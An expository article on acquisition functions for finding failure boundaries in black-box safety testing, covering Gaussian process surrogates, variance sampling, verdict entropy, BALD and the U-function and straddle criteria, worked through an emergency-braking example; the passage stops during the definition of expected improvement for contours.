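# Choosing the next safety test: uncertainty-driven and boundary-focused acquisition functions for locating failure boundaries

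## Failure boundaries, surrogate models and the sampling loop

An acquisition function is a rule for choosing the next test of a system when running many tests is impractical. Engineers run a few tests, fit a statistical model to the results, and use the rule to score every test they could run next. They run the test with the best score, add its result to the data, refit the model and score again. The aim is usually to find where safe behaviour turns into failure, or how often failure will occur in use, with dozens or hundreds of tests instead of many thousands. Much of the method comes from structural engineering, but it needs only the system's inputs and measured outcomes. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a neural network that detects runways from an approaching aircraft, with the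 glide slope angle and the distance to the runway as inputs.

### A braking test with two inputs

A simpler system with two inputs is an automatic emergency brake. A car travels at speed $v$, and its sensor detects a stationary obstacle at distance $d$. The system takes 1 s to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². During the reaction the car covers $v$ metres, and braking to a standstill takes another $v^2/(2 \cdot 8) = v^2/16$ metres. The distance left over is

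$$g(v,d) = d - \left(v + \frac{v^2}{16}\right).$$

At 20 m/s the car needs 20 + 25 = 45 m to stop. It stops 5 m short of an obstacle that the sensor detects at 50 m, but hits one detected at 40 m.

The input $x$ is the pair $(v,d)$. Engineers call the safety margin $g(x)$ the limit-state function. The system fails wherever $g(x) \le 0$, and those inputs make up the failure region. The failure boundary is the set of inputs where $g(x) = 0$. Here it is a curve through 16.25 m at 10 m/s, 45 m at 20 m/s and 86.25 m at 30 m/s.

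Now suppose nobody has the formula. Braking involves radar, software, hydraulics and tyres, and the only way to learn $g$ at a given speed and distance is to run a detailed simulation for an hour. The curve still exists, but each simulation gives the value of $g$ at only one point.

Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019) studied a closely related problem in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*. Their simulated car approached the end of a traffic jam in a bend and had to brake when its radar detected the last vehicle. They varied the car's speed (40 to 70 km/h), the speed of the vehicle ahead (5 to 20 km/h) and the opening angle of the radar (10 to 25 degrees), and recorded whether the car collided. In one run, the car collided at 47.27 km/h, with the other vehicle at 15.76 km/h and a radar angle of 11.36 degrees. In another, it avoided a collision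 at 46.97 km/h, with the other vehicle at 15.30 km/h and an angle of 13.33 degrees. None of these values is extreme within its range, so an engineer who checked one input at a time could easily have missed the collision.

### Failure probability and the price of random testing

The boundary alone does not determine how dangerous the brake is. That depends on how often cars meet the conditions on the wrong side of it. The operational distribution, with density $p(x)$, gives the probability of each input in real use, and the failure probability is the share of it that falls in the failure region:

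$$P_f = \int_{g(x) \le 0} p(x)\,dx.$$

Suppose cars always travel at 20 m/s and their detection distances are normally distributed with mean 76 m and standard deviation 10 m. A collision occurs if the detection distance is 45 m or less, which is at least 3.1 standard deviations below the mean, so $P_f$ is about 0.00097. If fog lowers the mean to 66 m, the brake and its failure boundary stay the same, but $P_f$ rises to about 0.018, more than eighteen times as high.

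The obvious way to estimate $P_f$ without a formula is Monte Carlo simulation: draw $N$ inputs at random from the operational distribution, test each one and report the fraction that fail. The method is unbiased and needs no assumptions about the shape of $g$. Its trouble is the price. The estimate has variance $P_f(1-P_f)/N$, so its standard error relative to $P_f$ itself is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P_f}{N P_f}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N P_f}}.$$

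Since $N P_f$ is the expected number of failures, the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many failures the tests find. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, or about 100,000 tests when the failure probability is 0.001. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (Sudret, 2012) gives the rule of thumb that a failure probability of $10^{-r}$ needs roughly $10^{r+2}$ runs for 10% accuracy. The formula in *Rare Event Simulation* (2015), $N = 1/(P_f\,\delta^2)$ for a relative error $\delta$, gives the same figure.

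At an hour per run, 100,000 tests take more than eleven years on one machine. A team that can run only 1,000 tests has about a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

Most of that effort is wasted because the Monte Carlo estimate reduces each test to a pass or a fail. A run that ends with 30 m to spare is good evidence that similar runs would also end safely, while one that ends with half a metre to spare suggests that the boundary is near. To use this information, the engineer needs a model of how the margin at one input relates to the margin at another.

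### The Gaussian process

Such a model is a surrogate: a cheap stand-in for $g$, fitted to the tests already run, that predicts the outcomes of tests nobody has run. The usual choice is a Gaussian process. It rests on the assumption that similar inputs have similar margins, and a function called the kernel makes "similar" precise by giving the covariance between the margins at any two inputs. A common kernel is the squared exponential. For the braking test it reads

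$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(v-v')^2}{2\ell_v^2} - \frac{(d-d')^2}{2\ell_d^2}\right).$$

The constant $s$ sets how far margins typically deviate from their average. The length scales $\ell_v$ and $\ell_d$ set how quickly the correlation between margins falls as their inputs move apart. The chapter *Regression* in Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on Gaussian processes informally describes a length scale as the distance one has to move before the function can change significantly. With this kernel, the margins at two inputs have a correlation of 0.61 when the inputs are one length scale apart and 0.01 when they are three apart.

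A Gaussian process treats the unknown margins as random variables and assumes that any finite set of them has a joint normal distribution, with some mean $m$ and covariances from the kernel. Before the first test, this describes a vast family of possible curves. *Regression* illustrates the effect of the data by drawing curves from this family at random and discarding every one that misses a measured point. At an untested input $x$, the remaining curves have an average height $\mu(x)$ and a spread $\sigma(x)$.

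Nobody has to draw the curves, because the normal distribution gives the answer directly. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the list of measured margins, $K$ the table of covariances between the tested inputs, and $\mathbf{k}(x)$ the list of covariances between $x$ and each tested input. Then

$$\mu(x) = m + \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top} K^{-1} (\mathbf{g} - m\mathbf{1}),$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top} K^{-1}\, \mathbf{k}(x).$$

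The first formula starts from the average and adds a weighted sum of the test results' deviations from it. Tests near $x$ have large covariances with it, so they get the most weight, while $K^{-1}$ keeps two nearly identical tests from counting twice. The second formula starts from the original variance and subtracts the part the tests account for.

As a small example of the formulas, suppose the speed is fixed at 20 m/s, so the true margin is $d - 45$, and detection distances range from 40 to 100 m. The parameters are $m$ = 20 m, $s$ = 20 m and $\ell_d$ = 10 m. Two tests, at 40 m and 60 m, return margins of −5 m and 15 m.

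| Detection distance | True margin | Predicted mean μ | Standard deviation σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m (tested) | −5 | −5.0 | 0 |
| 45 m | 0 | −2.4 | 8.4 |
| 50 m | 5 | 4.0 | 11.9 |
| 60 m (tested) | 15 | 15.0 | 0 |
| 70 m | 25 | 18.7 | 15.8 |
| 100 m | 55 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

At the two tested distances, the mean equals the measurement and the standard deviation is zero, because every surviving curve passes through those points. This holds only if the simulation always returns the same result for the same test. If repeated runs differ, a noise term is added to the diagonal of $K$, and testing a point reduces the uncertainty about the underlying margin there but doesn't eliminate it. Between the tests, $\sigma$ rises and then falls. Far from both, the mean and standard deviation each return toward 20, their value before any test.

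The predicted boundary, where $\mu$ crosses zero, is at 47 m, two metres from the true boundary, which is decent for two tests. In the last row, a car that detects the obstacle at 100 m stops with 55 m to spare, yet the model assigns it a one-in-six chance of crashing because the kernel doesn't encode that more distance is always safer.

The second formula also contains no measured outcomes, so for a given kernel $\sigma$ depends only on where the tests were, a property that Robert Gramacy stresses in the textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression*. If the two tests had returned margins of 500 m, the last column would be the same. So $\sigma$ alone gives no information about where the boundary lies, except indirectly, when the outcomes change the engineer's estimate of the kernel's settings.

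Those settings strongly affect $\sigma$. Midway between the two tests, at 50 m, $\sigma$ is 11.9 m with a length scale of 10 m. It rises to 20.0 m, the value it would have without any tests, if the length scale is 3 m, and falls to 1.6 m if the length scale is 30 m. Plots in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) show the same effect, with uncertainty climbing quickly on either side of each data point when the length scale is short.

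Engineers usually estimate the length scales from the test results by picking the values that make the observed margins most probable. With only a handful of tests, the estimate is unreliable. The choice of kernel family is a further assumption. The squared exponential kernel produces infinitely differentiable curves, while the Matérn kernels, a popular alternative, allow rougher ones. Moss and colleagues chose a very rough Matérn kernel because it permits more variation between neighbouring inputs. A radar that suddenly loses the car ahead in a bend could produce a jump in the margin that neither family models well.

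If the model fits the system badly, its predictions are inaccurate and, as *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions* (2026) notes, its variance is no longer an accurate guide to the true error. This is a problem because nearly all acquisition functions assume that $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are accurate.

Sudret warns against confusing $\sigma(x)$ with the operational distribution. $\sigma(x)$ measures ignorance about the system, which more tests reduce, whereas the operational distribution describes variation in the world, such as fog and traffic, that remains however many tests are run.

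### The loop

The surrogate turns testing into a cycle. Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021), in *Active learning for structural reliability*, surveyed the methods that engineers use and found that nearly all of them follow the same plan:

1. Run a small first batch of tests, typically some tens, spread evenly over the input space.
2. Fit the surrogate model to all results so far.
3. Estimate the failure probability from the surrogate.
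4. Stop if the estimate is good enough or the budget has run out.
5. Otherwise score the candidate tests with an acquisition function, run the best one, add its result and return to step 2.

The first batch of tests has to be chosen without a model, since none exists yet. Most teams use a Latin hypercube, which divides the range of each input into as many slices as there are tests and puts exactly one test in each slice. This avoids the clumps and gaps of random sampling. In the traffic-jam study, Batsch and colleagues compared the two methods. For each, they estimated the boundary from 100 scenarios and again from 1,000, then measured the largest distance between the two estimates in the input space. This distance was 3.75 for Latin hypercube samples and 4.75 for random ones, so the even spread helped only somewhat.

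Batsch and colleagues chose all their scenarios in advance, without a sampling loop. They estimated the boundary with two sampling methods. The two estimates were up to 4.5 apart with 100 scenarios each, and up to 1.25 apart with 1,000 each. Ten times as many scenarios reduced the maximum gap by less than a factor of four, presumably because most of the extra scenarios fell far from the boundary. Small failure regions are a worse problem. Booth and Renganathan (2025) point out in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* that an evenly spread design can miss such a region altogether when the budget is tight.

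In step 3, the engineer draws millions of inputs from the operational distribution and counts those with $\mu(x) \le 0$. Monte Carlo simulation needs 100,000 runs or more, which is practical here because a run of the surrogate takes very little computation. With millions of samples, the sampling error is almost zero, but the surrogate's own error remains and can be large. In the two-test example, the predicted boundary lies at 47 m instead of 45 m. With detection distances around a mean of 76 m, this small shift gives an estimated failure probability of about 0.0019, when the true value is 0.00097. Booth and Renganathan note that surrogates in general misclassify inputs close to the boundary, even where their predictions are quite accurate, and that these mistakes carry over into the estimate.

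An error far from the boundary, however, does no harm as long as the sign is right. At 100 m, the surrogate predicts a margin of 20 when the true margin is 55, but the count of failures does not change. Moustapha and colleagues take as the premise of the whole approach that only the sign of $g$ matters for describing the failure region. A good set of tests for this purpose may therefore yield a surrogate that predicts the margin poorly over most of the input space.

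In step 5, variance sampling picks the candidate with the largest $\sigma$. In the example that is 100 m, the far end of the range, where the car is in no danger. A boundary-focused criterion favors candidates whose predicted margin is close to zero, usually relative to $\sigma$, and would pick a point near 47 m. The second choice looks clearly better when the true formula is known, but the case is less clear when it isn't, because an untested stretch may contain a failure region that the model does not predict. Exploration means searching such stretches, while boundary refinement, or exploitation, means testing close to the estimated boundary to locate it more precisely.

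Moran and Morato (2026), in *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning*, also sort the rules by how much computation they need. Pointwise criteria use only $\mu$ and $\sigma$ at the candidate, while look-ahead criteria need far more computation because they estimate how a new test would change the whole model.

Their own experiments illustrate a full run. They started from 10 Latin hypercube tests and fitted a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel. At every step they drew a million candidates from the operational distribution, computed $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each, ran the best test and refitted the kernel's settings. They also estimated the failure probability at each step from ten million surrogate predictions. They stopped at 200 tests for problems with two inputs and at 500 for problems with more. With pointwise criteria, a run of 200 tests took about half an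 hour of computing. Their test functions were formulas that took almost no time to evaluate, so this half hour is essentially the method's overhead, which is negligible next to 200 hours of simulation.

The time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests. This is not a problem for a few hundred tests, but it becomes one for many thousands.

Some systems report only pass or fail. The loop still works if the Gaussian process models a hidden score and an S-shaped function converts that score into a probability of failure. Batsch and colleagues and Moss and colleagues both did this. A binary result carries less information than a margin, though, because a crash at walking pace and a crash at full speed count the same.

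### Where the method came from

The loop draws on three fields, each with its own vocabulary. Structural reliability, which estimates the chance that a bridge or building will fail under uncertain loads, developed in the mid-1970s. Its practitioners at first replaced slow calculations with simple polynomials. The Gaussian process came from mining, where it is called "kriging" after the South African engineer D. Krige, who devised a statistical method for estimating ore reserves in 1951. Matheron turned the method into a general theory in 1963. In 1989 Sacks and colleagues applied the idea to computer experiments, where the "location" of a measurement is a setting of the simulation's inputs rather than a point on a map.

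According to Sudret, structural engineers began using kriging only in 2004 and 2005, and at first did not use its variance to choose new tests. Methods by Bichon and colleagues in 2008 and Echard and colleagues in 2011 changed that, and most later work builds on these two. Moustapha and colleagues trace the change to machine learning, which had long studied how an algorithm can select its own training examples, called "active learning". The 2008 method adapted its criterion from Bayesian optimization, which uses the same loop to find the input with the best outcome instead of the boundary between good and bad outcomes.

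The vocabularies never merged. Di Fiore, Nardelli and Mainini (2023), in *Active Learning and Bayesian Optimization*, complain that authors use "active learning", "adaptive sampling" and "Bayesian optimization" as complete synonyms, although the three only overlap. In machine learning the search for a boundary goes by "level set estimation", and Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Unifying Active Learning Problems*, exploit its kinship with Bayesian optimization to derive criteria for both. A rough dictionary:

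| Idea | Structural reliability | Computer experiments | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure boundary | limit-state surface | contour | level set |
| Gaussian process | kriging | surrogate, emulator | Gaussian process regression |
| Acquisition function | learning function | acquisition criterion | acquisition function |
| Tests already run | experimental design | design | training set |
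| Choosing further tests near the boundary | enrichment | contour location | level set estimation |

Sign conventions also differ. Structural engineers count $g \le 0$ as failure, while Booth and Renganathan, writing as statisticians, count a response $f$ above a threshold $t$ as failure. Setting $g = t - f$ converts the second convention to the first.

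## Uncertainty about the measured outcome and uncertainty about pass or fail

"Uncertainty sampling" can mean choosing the test whose margin is most uncertain or the test whose pass/fail result is most uncertain, and these two tests can be far apart in the input space. Variance sampling is the first kind and picks the input with the largest $\sigma(x)$. In machine learning, the term usually refers to the second kind, which picks the example whose class (here, pass or fail) is most uncertain.

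One Gaussian process supplies both quantities. Its prediction for each margin is a normal distribution, so the chance it gives to failure at $x$ is

$$p(x) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The verdict is least certain where $p(x)$ is one half, which happens where $\mu(x) = 0$, on the predicted boundary. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits:

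$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and zero when the verdict is certain. For the braking test at 20 m/s, after the tests at 40 m and 60 m, the model gives these values:

| Detection distance | μ | σ | Chance of failure | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 m | −0.1 | 10.6 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 50 m | 4.0 | 11.9 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| 70 m | 18.7 | 15.8 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
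| 100 m | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0.16 | 0.63 |

Variance sampling picks 100 m and verdict uncertainty picks 47 m. The entropy is higher at 100 m than at 70 m, so verdict uncertainty doesn't rule out untested stretches. But the entropy at 100 m depends on the average margin of 20 m that the engineer assumed before testing. With an assumed average of 60 m, the chance of failure at 100 m would be about 0.001 and the entropy about 0.015 bits, while $\sigma$ would still be 20 m.

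In *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, Lewis and Gale (1994) named the verdict-based rule "uncertainty sampling". They trained programs to recognise ten news topics from headlines, with each topic covering fewer than one headline in 200. Training began with three headlines on the topic. In each of 249 rounds, a program estimated the probability that each unlabelled headline was on the topic, and the experimenters looked up the labels of four headlines whose probability was closest to one half. In most cases, fewer than 1,000 labels gave results that random selection needed 100,000 or more to match.

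Part of that gap may come from a weakness in the training method, because on six topics the programs did better when trained on 999 chosen headlines than on all 319,463. The procedure also took a long time to find more examples of a topic when the three it started with were unrepresentative. A safety team that has never seen its system fail has no examples of failure to start with.

### Variance sampling ignores the results

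In the braking example, variance sampling puts the third test at 100 m and the fourth at 80 m, which completes an even grid of 40, 60, 80 and 100 m. The fifth and sixth tests are at 50 m and 90 m. The 50 m test is near the true boundary at 45 m only by chance.

Since $\sigma$ does not depend on the measured margins, this sequence would stay the same if worn brakes moved the boundary to 85 m. An engineer who fixes the kernel's settings can write the whole test plan before the first run. *Convergence rate of the data-independent P-greedy algorithm in kernel-based approximation* (2016) uses "data-independent" for this property, and Jarl, Scragg and Bånkestad (2026), in *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design*, call such rules "open-loop".

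This is useful to a team that can run ten simulations at once and so must choose ten inputs before any result arrives. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026) explain the usual method in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*. After choosing an input, the team adds it to the list, recomputes $\sigma$ as if its result were in, holds $\mu$ fixed and chooses the next one. The method also works for criteria that combine $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

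Wenzel, Santin and Haasdonk (2019), in *A novel class of stabilized greedy kernel approximation algorithms*, proved that variance sampling spreads tests evenly, without clumps or large holes, when the tests are noise-free and the kernel is of the Matérn type. The ratio of the radius of the largest empty ball between tests to the distance between the two closest tests stays below a fixed constant, however many tests are added. Any failure region large enough to contain the largest empty ball must contain a test. Verdict-based sampling has no such guarantee. The number of tests needed rises steeply with the number of inputs, since halving the largest gap takes about 4 times as many tests with two inputs and 64 times as many with six.

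On a limited budget, variance sampling spreads tests less evenly than the theorem suggests. An input at the edge of its range has neighbours on only one side, so $\sigma$ stays high there and variance sampling runs too many tests along the edges. Jarl and colleagues found that with small budgets this can make variance sampling worse than a design fixed in advance, and that scaling the variance down near the edges corrects the problem.

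Results affect the plan only when the engineer re-estimates the kernel's length scales. *Learning a Spatial Field in Minimum Time with a Team of Robots* (2019) notes that planning may then have to adapt to the data. But a standard kernel has one length scale per input for the entire space, so a sudden drop in the margin at 45 m shortens the length scale at 90 m just as much. When Jarl and colleagues refitted the kernel after every test, the choice of tests changed little.

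### What aiming at the boundary can save

With one parameter, the saving is easy to calculate. Suppose the brake fails below some distance between 40 m and 100 m and stops in time above it. Bisection tests the middle of the range, keeps the half that must contain the boundary and repeats. Tests at 70, 55 and 47.5 m pass, and the test at 43.75 m fails. After three more tests, the boundary lies between 44.7 m and 45.2 m, an interval less than 1% of the original range. An evenly spaced grid needs about 100 tests to match these seven. Narrowing the interval to 0.1% takes about 1,000 tests with a grid and 10 with bisection. In general, Castro and Nowak state in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* that after $n$ tests the midpoint of the remaining interval differs from the boundary by at most $2^{-(n+1)}$ of the range.

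Bisection works because there is only one boundary point. After the pass at 70 m, it stops searching beyond that distance, so unlike the grid, it would miss a radar fault that causes crashes between 85 m and 90 m.

Dividing the range of each of $d$ inputs into steps of relative size $\varepsilon$ gives a grid of about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ cells. A smooth boundary has one dimension fewer than the input space, so it crosses only about $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)}$ of them. That is 100 of 10,000 cells with two inputs and 1% steps, and 100,000 of a million with six inputs and 10% steps. Aiming at the boundary therefore reduces the number of tests by a factor of about $1/\varepsilon$ for any $d$, but the number still grows exponentially with $d$.

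Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation*, proved that the boundary cannot be much smaller than this for any continuous margin that takes both positive and negative values. They contrast this with optimization, where there are typically only one or a few best inputs and the search can need far fewer evaluations.

Their algorithm generalises bisection by using the size of the margin. It divides the input space into cubes, tests the centre of each, discards the cubes whose margin is too far from zero to contain the boundary, and divides the rest into smaller cubes. At 20 m/s the braking margin changes by one metre per metre of detection distance, so a single test at 75 m, with a margin of 30 m, rules out failure at every distance above 45 m. The assumed limit on how fast the margin can change excludes a hidden failure region here.

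In the worst case, even this algorithm needs as many tests as a grid, up to a constant factor. This happens when the margin is near zero everywhere, so that no test can settle whether the points around it pass or fail. For better-behaved functions, such as convex ones, the exponent drops from $d$ to $d-1$.

### Rates for smooth boundaries

The tester can save more tests when the boundary is smooth, because they can interpolate. Suppose the braking test covers speeds from 10 to 30 m/s and distances from 10 to 100 m. The tester can bisect the distance at five speeds, 5 m/s apart, using seven tests at each, and join the five estimates with straight lines. Bisection leaves an error of at most 0.35 m and the straight lines add at most 0.39 m, so 35 tests locate the whole curve to within a metre. Evenly spaced tests would need 635 to locate the same five points as accurately.

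Castro and Nowak analysed this strategy for any number of inputs. With $M$ search lines along each of the other $d-1$ inputs, it takes about $M^{d-1}$ searches. The interpolation error shrinks as $M^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ measures the boundary's smoothness. It is 1 if the boundary's slope is bounded and 2 if its curvature is bounded. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)/\alpha}$ searches. This is the number of cells on the boundary when $\alpha = 1$, and the square root of that number when $\alpha = 2$.

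They also allowed random outcomes, where the same test may sometimes pass and sometimes fail, for instance because tyre grip varies. Let $\eta(x)$ be the true chance of failure at $x$. The boundary is now the set where $\eta(x)$ is one half, although a safety engineer may care more about where it exceeds one in a thousand. Noise makes the search harder if $\eta$ changes gradually near the boundary. Close to the boundary, $\eta$ differs from one half by an amount proportional to $d^{\kappa - 1}$, where $d$ is the distance to the boundary and a larger $\kappa$ means a more gradual change. With $\kappa = 1$ the chance jumps at the boundary, for example from 10% to 90%, and with $\kappa = 2$ it passes through one half at a steady slope.

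Performance is the excess error, the extra probability of calling a verdict wrongly compared with someone who knows the true boundary. With $\rho = (d-1)/\alpha$, the best possible rates after $n$ tests, up to constants and logarithms, are

$$n^{-\kappa/(2\kappa+\rho-2)} \text{ for adaptive testing}, \qquad n^{-\kappa/(2\kappa+\rho-1)} \text{ for tests chosen in advance.}$$

For a boundary with $\alpha = 2$, these rates imply that cutting the excess error to a tenth multiplies the number of tests as follows:

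| Inputs | Chance of failure at the boundary | Adaptive testing | Tests chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | jumps (κ = 1) | 3 times | 32 times |
| 2 | steady slope (κ = 2) | 18 times | 56 times |
| 3 | jumps (κ = 1) | 10 times | 100 times |
| 3 | steady slope (κ = 2) | 32 times | 100 times |

The advantage of choosing tests adaptively disappears as $\kappa$ grows. If the chance of failure is almost flat around one half, results near the boundary hardly indicate which side they came from. Even with a steady slope, locating the boundary takes many runs. Suppose the chance of failure changes by 5 percentage points per metre. One metre from the boundary it is 55% or 45%, and telling that apart from 50% takes about 400 runs. Locating the boundary ten times more precisely takes a hundred times as many runs, whereas noise-free bisection needs three or four more tests.

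The rates depend on strict assumptions. Every search line must cross the boundary exactly once, as in the braking test, where each speed has a single critical distance. No part of the input space may be far rarer than another, because the constants that the rates omit can then be large. In the braking example, the operational distribution is less than one-hundredth as dense at 45 m as at 76 m. Castro and Nowak's algorithm also needs $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ in advance, which are unknown in practice. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (Locatelli, Carpentier and Kpotufe, 2017) removes that requirement and loses only logarithmic factors in the rates, but it still assumes a single crossing.

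The gain from adaptive testing also depends on the form of the assumptions. *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) reports that this gain may be small when inputs are spread almost uniformly, because random tests already cover the boundary well.

Bisection can lose its savings when there is more than one crossing between pass and fail. Suppose failures occupy one short stretch of a line, 1% of the range, at an unknown place. Until a test lands in that stretch, every result is a pass and doesn't indicate which half contains the failures, so the search takes on the order of 100 tests, as a grid would. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) reviews results showing that for many problems adaptive testing has no advantage in the worst case.

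He also explains that the negative results weaken greatly if the tester only has to find a good boundary, without establishing that it is good. If a system never fails, a tester who guesses "no failures" after five passes is right, but ruling out a failure stretch of 1% still takes about 100 tests. A safety case usually has to rule out such failures, so the large savings in the table apply to it only if engineers can justify assuming a single crossing on other grounds.

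### When the same test can pass and fail

The verdict-based rule can also waste tests when outcomes are random. Suppose that on an icy road the car hits the obstacle in half of all runs at a certain speed and distance. After a thousand runs the engineer knows this chance accurately, but the entropy of the next verdict is still 1 bit, the maximum. A rule that picks the input with the highest entropy would keep testing the same one.

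The remedy is to separate uncertainty that more tests can reduce (often called epistemic) from uncertainty that they cannot (aleatoric). The division depends on which inputs the engineer records. For example, if tyre temperature determines which runs end in a crash, recording it turns some of the aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a score that does the separation, called BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement). Let $y$ be the verdict of a test at $x$, $D$ the results so far and $\theta$ the unknown truth about the system. The score is

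$$\mathrm{BALD}(x) = H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big].$$

The first term is the entropy of the pass-or-fail result given the tests run so far. The second is the average entropy that would remain even if we knew the truth about the system, and no number of tests can remove it. The difference is the mutual information between the result and the truth about the system, which is how much we should expect to learn from the test.

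Suppose the engineer has tested the icy road often and considers failure chances of 45% and 55% equally likely, but has run few tests in fog and considers failure chances of 5% and 65% equally likely there.

| | Ice | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of failure | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Entropy of the next verdict (bits) | 1.000 | 0.934 |
| Average entropy if the truth were known | 0.993 | 0.610 |
| BALD score | 0.007 | 0.324 |

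Entropy alone selects ice for the next test, while BALD selects fog. In fog, the higher failure chance has a 50% probability of being correct. A crash would raise that to 93%, and a pass would lower it to 27%. On ice, either result would change the corresponding probability by only five percentage points.

For a Gaussian process that models pass or fail through a hidden score, Houlsby and colleagues derived a close approximation that uses only the score's mean and standard deviation at $x$:

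$$h\left(\Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)\right) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+C^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(\sigma^2+C^2)}\right), \qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{\pi\ln 2}{2}} \approx 1.04.$$

On the predicted boundary, where $\mu = 0$, the first term is 1 bit for any $\sigma$. But the whole score rises from about 0.005 bits when $\sigma$ is 0.1 to about 0.67 bits when $\sigma$ is 3. BALD therefore gives higher scores to parts of the boundary where the model has less information.

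The same principle gives variance sampling when the test returns a margin instead of pass or fail. If measurement noise has the same standard deviation $\tau$ everywhere, one measurement provides $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + \sigma^2(x)/\tau^2)$ bits of information, which is largest where $\sigma$ is largest. Variance sampling therefore selects tests for what they reveal about the margin rather than about pass or fail, even where only the margin's sign matters and that sign is already clear.

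Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD on artificial data with a block of randomly labelled points lying across the boundary. BALD did well there, while the entropy rule did poorly, as expected. The two were equivalent on a checkerboard pattern without noise, and the entropy rule did just as well as BALD on many of eight real data sets. For a simulator that always returns the same result for the same input, the second term of BALD is zero, so the score is the entropy of the verdict. The second term matters for road tests, simulations with random traffic and any other setting where the same test can pass one time and fail another.

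## Criteria that score each candidate test by itself

Without noise, verdict entropy depends only on the distance of a candidate test's predicted margin from zero, $|\mu|$, and the standard deviation of that prediction, $\sigma$. Several other scores use the same two quantities. Moran and Morato proved that the best-known ones never rank a candidate first if another is both closer to zero and more uncertain. Otherwise, their rankings differ because they trade closeness against uncertainty at very different rates.

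Suppose a team can run one of three tests, A, B or C, whose margins are measured in metres. The model predicts that A lies almost exactly on the boundary, with very little uncertainty about its margin. It predicts that C lies well clear of the boundary, but with high uncertainty. B is in between. The table gives their scores under the rules defined below.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
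| Distance of μ from zero | 0.02 | 1.0 | 3.0 | |
| σ (variance sampling) | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1.5 | C |
| U-function (smallest wins) | 0.40 | 1.25 | 2.00 | A |
| Misclassification probability | 0.345 | 0.106 | 0.023 | A |
| Verdict entropy (bits) | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.16 | A |
| Straddle | 0.08 | 0.57 | −0.06 | B |
| Expected feasibility | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.57 | B |
| Expected improvement for contours | 0.007 | 1.26 | 2.29 | C |

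### The U-function and the straddle score

Echard and colleagues introduced the U-function in 2011. It counts the standard deviations between the predicted margin and zero,

$$U(x) = \frac{|\mu(x)|}{\sigma(x)},$$

and the team runs the test with the smallest $U$. That is A, where the model has a 34% chance of calling the verdict wrongly, against 11% at B and 2% at C. If the only aim were to correct the single most doubtful verdict, A would be the right choice. But the model is already 95% sure that A's margin lies within about 12 cm of zero. Where the margin changes by a metre per metre, as it does with detection distance in the braking test, a run at A can shift the estimated boundary by only a few centimetres. B's margin is uncertain by more than a metre and a half in either direction.

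The straddle score gives more weight to the size of the uncertainty. Bryan, Schneider and colleagues, in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, proposed it in 2005 for a problem in cosmology. They wanted to know which combinations of seven parameters of the universe fit measurements of the cosmic microwave background, and each simulation took about three minutes. Their score is

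$$\text{straddle}(x) = 1.96\,\sigma(x) - |\mu(x)|.$$

The model's 95% interval for the margin is $\mu \pm 1.96\sigma$. If the interval contains zero, the straddle score is the distance from zero to the nearer end. If B's predicted margin is positive, its interval runs from −0.57 to 2.57 m, so its score is 0.57. A's interval also contains zero, but it is so narrow that its score is low. C's interval runs from 0.06 to 5.94 m and just excludes zero, so its score is negative. A negative score means that, under the model, the chance of a wrong verdict is less than 2.5%.

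The constant 1.96 is arbitrary here, and changing it can change which test is chosen. If the score is written as $\kappa\sigma - |\mu|$, the rule picks test A for $\kappa$ below 1.31, B for $\kappa$ between 1.31 and 2.86, and C for larger values. With $\kappa = 0$ it picks the test whose predicted margin is closest to zero, and as $\kappa$ grows it approaches variance sampling.

### Rewards for landing near the boundary

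Two other scores define a reward for each possible result of a test and average it over the model's normal distribution for the margin. Both appeared in 2008 and adapt expected improvement, a Bayesian optimization criterion that averages how far a test might beat the best result so far.

Ranjan and colleagues published expected improvement for contours. With the boundary at zero, the reward for a measured margin $g$ is

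$$I = \epsilon^2 - \min(g^2, \epsilon^2), \qquad \epsilon = \alpha\,\sigma(x).$$

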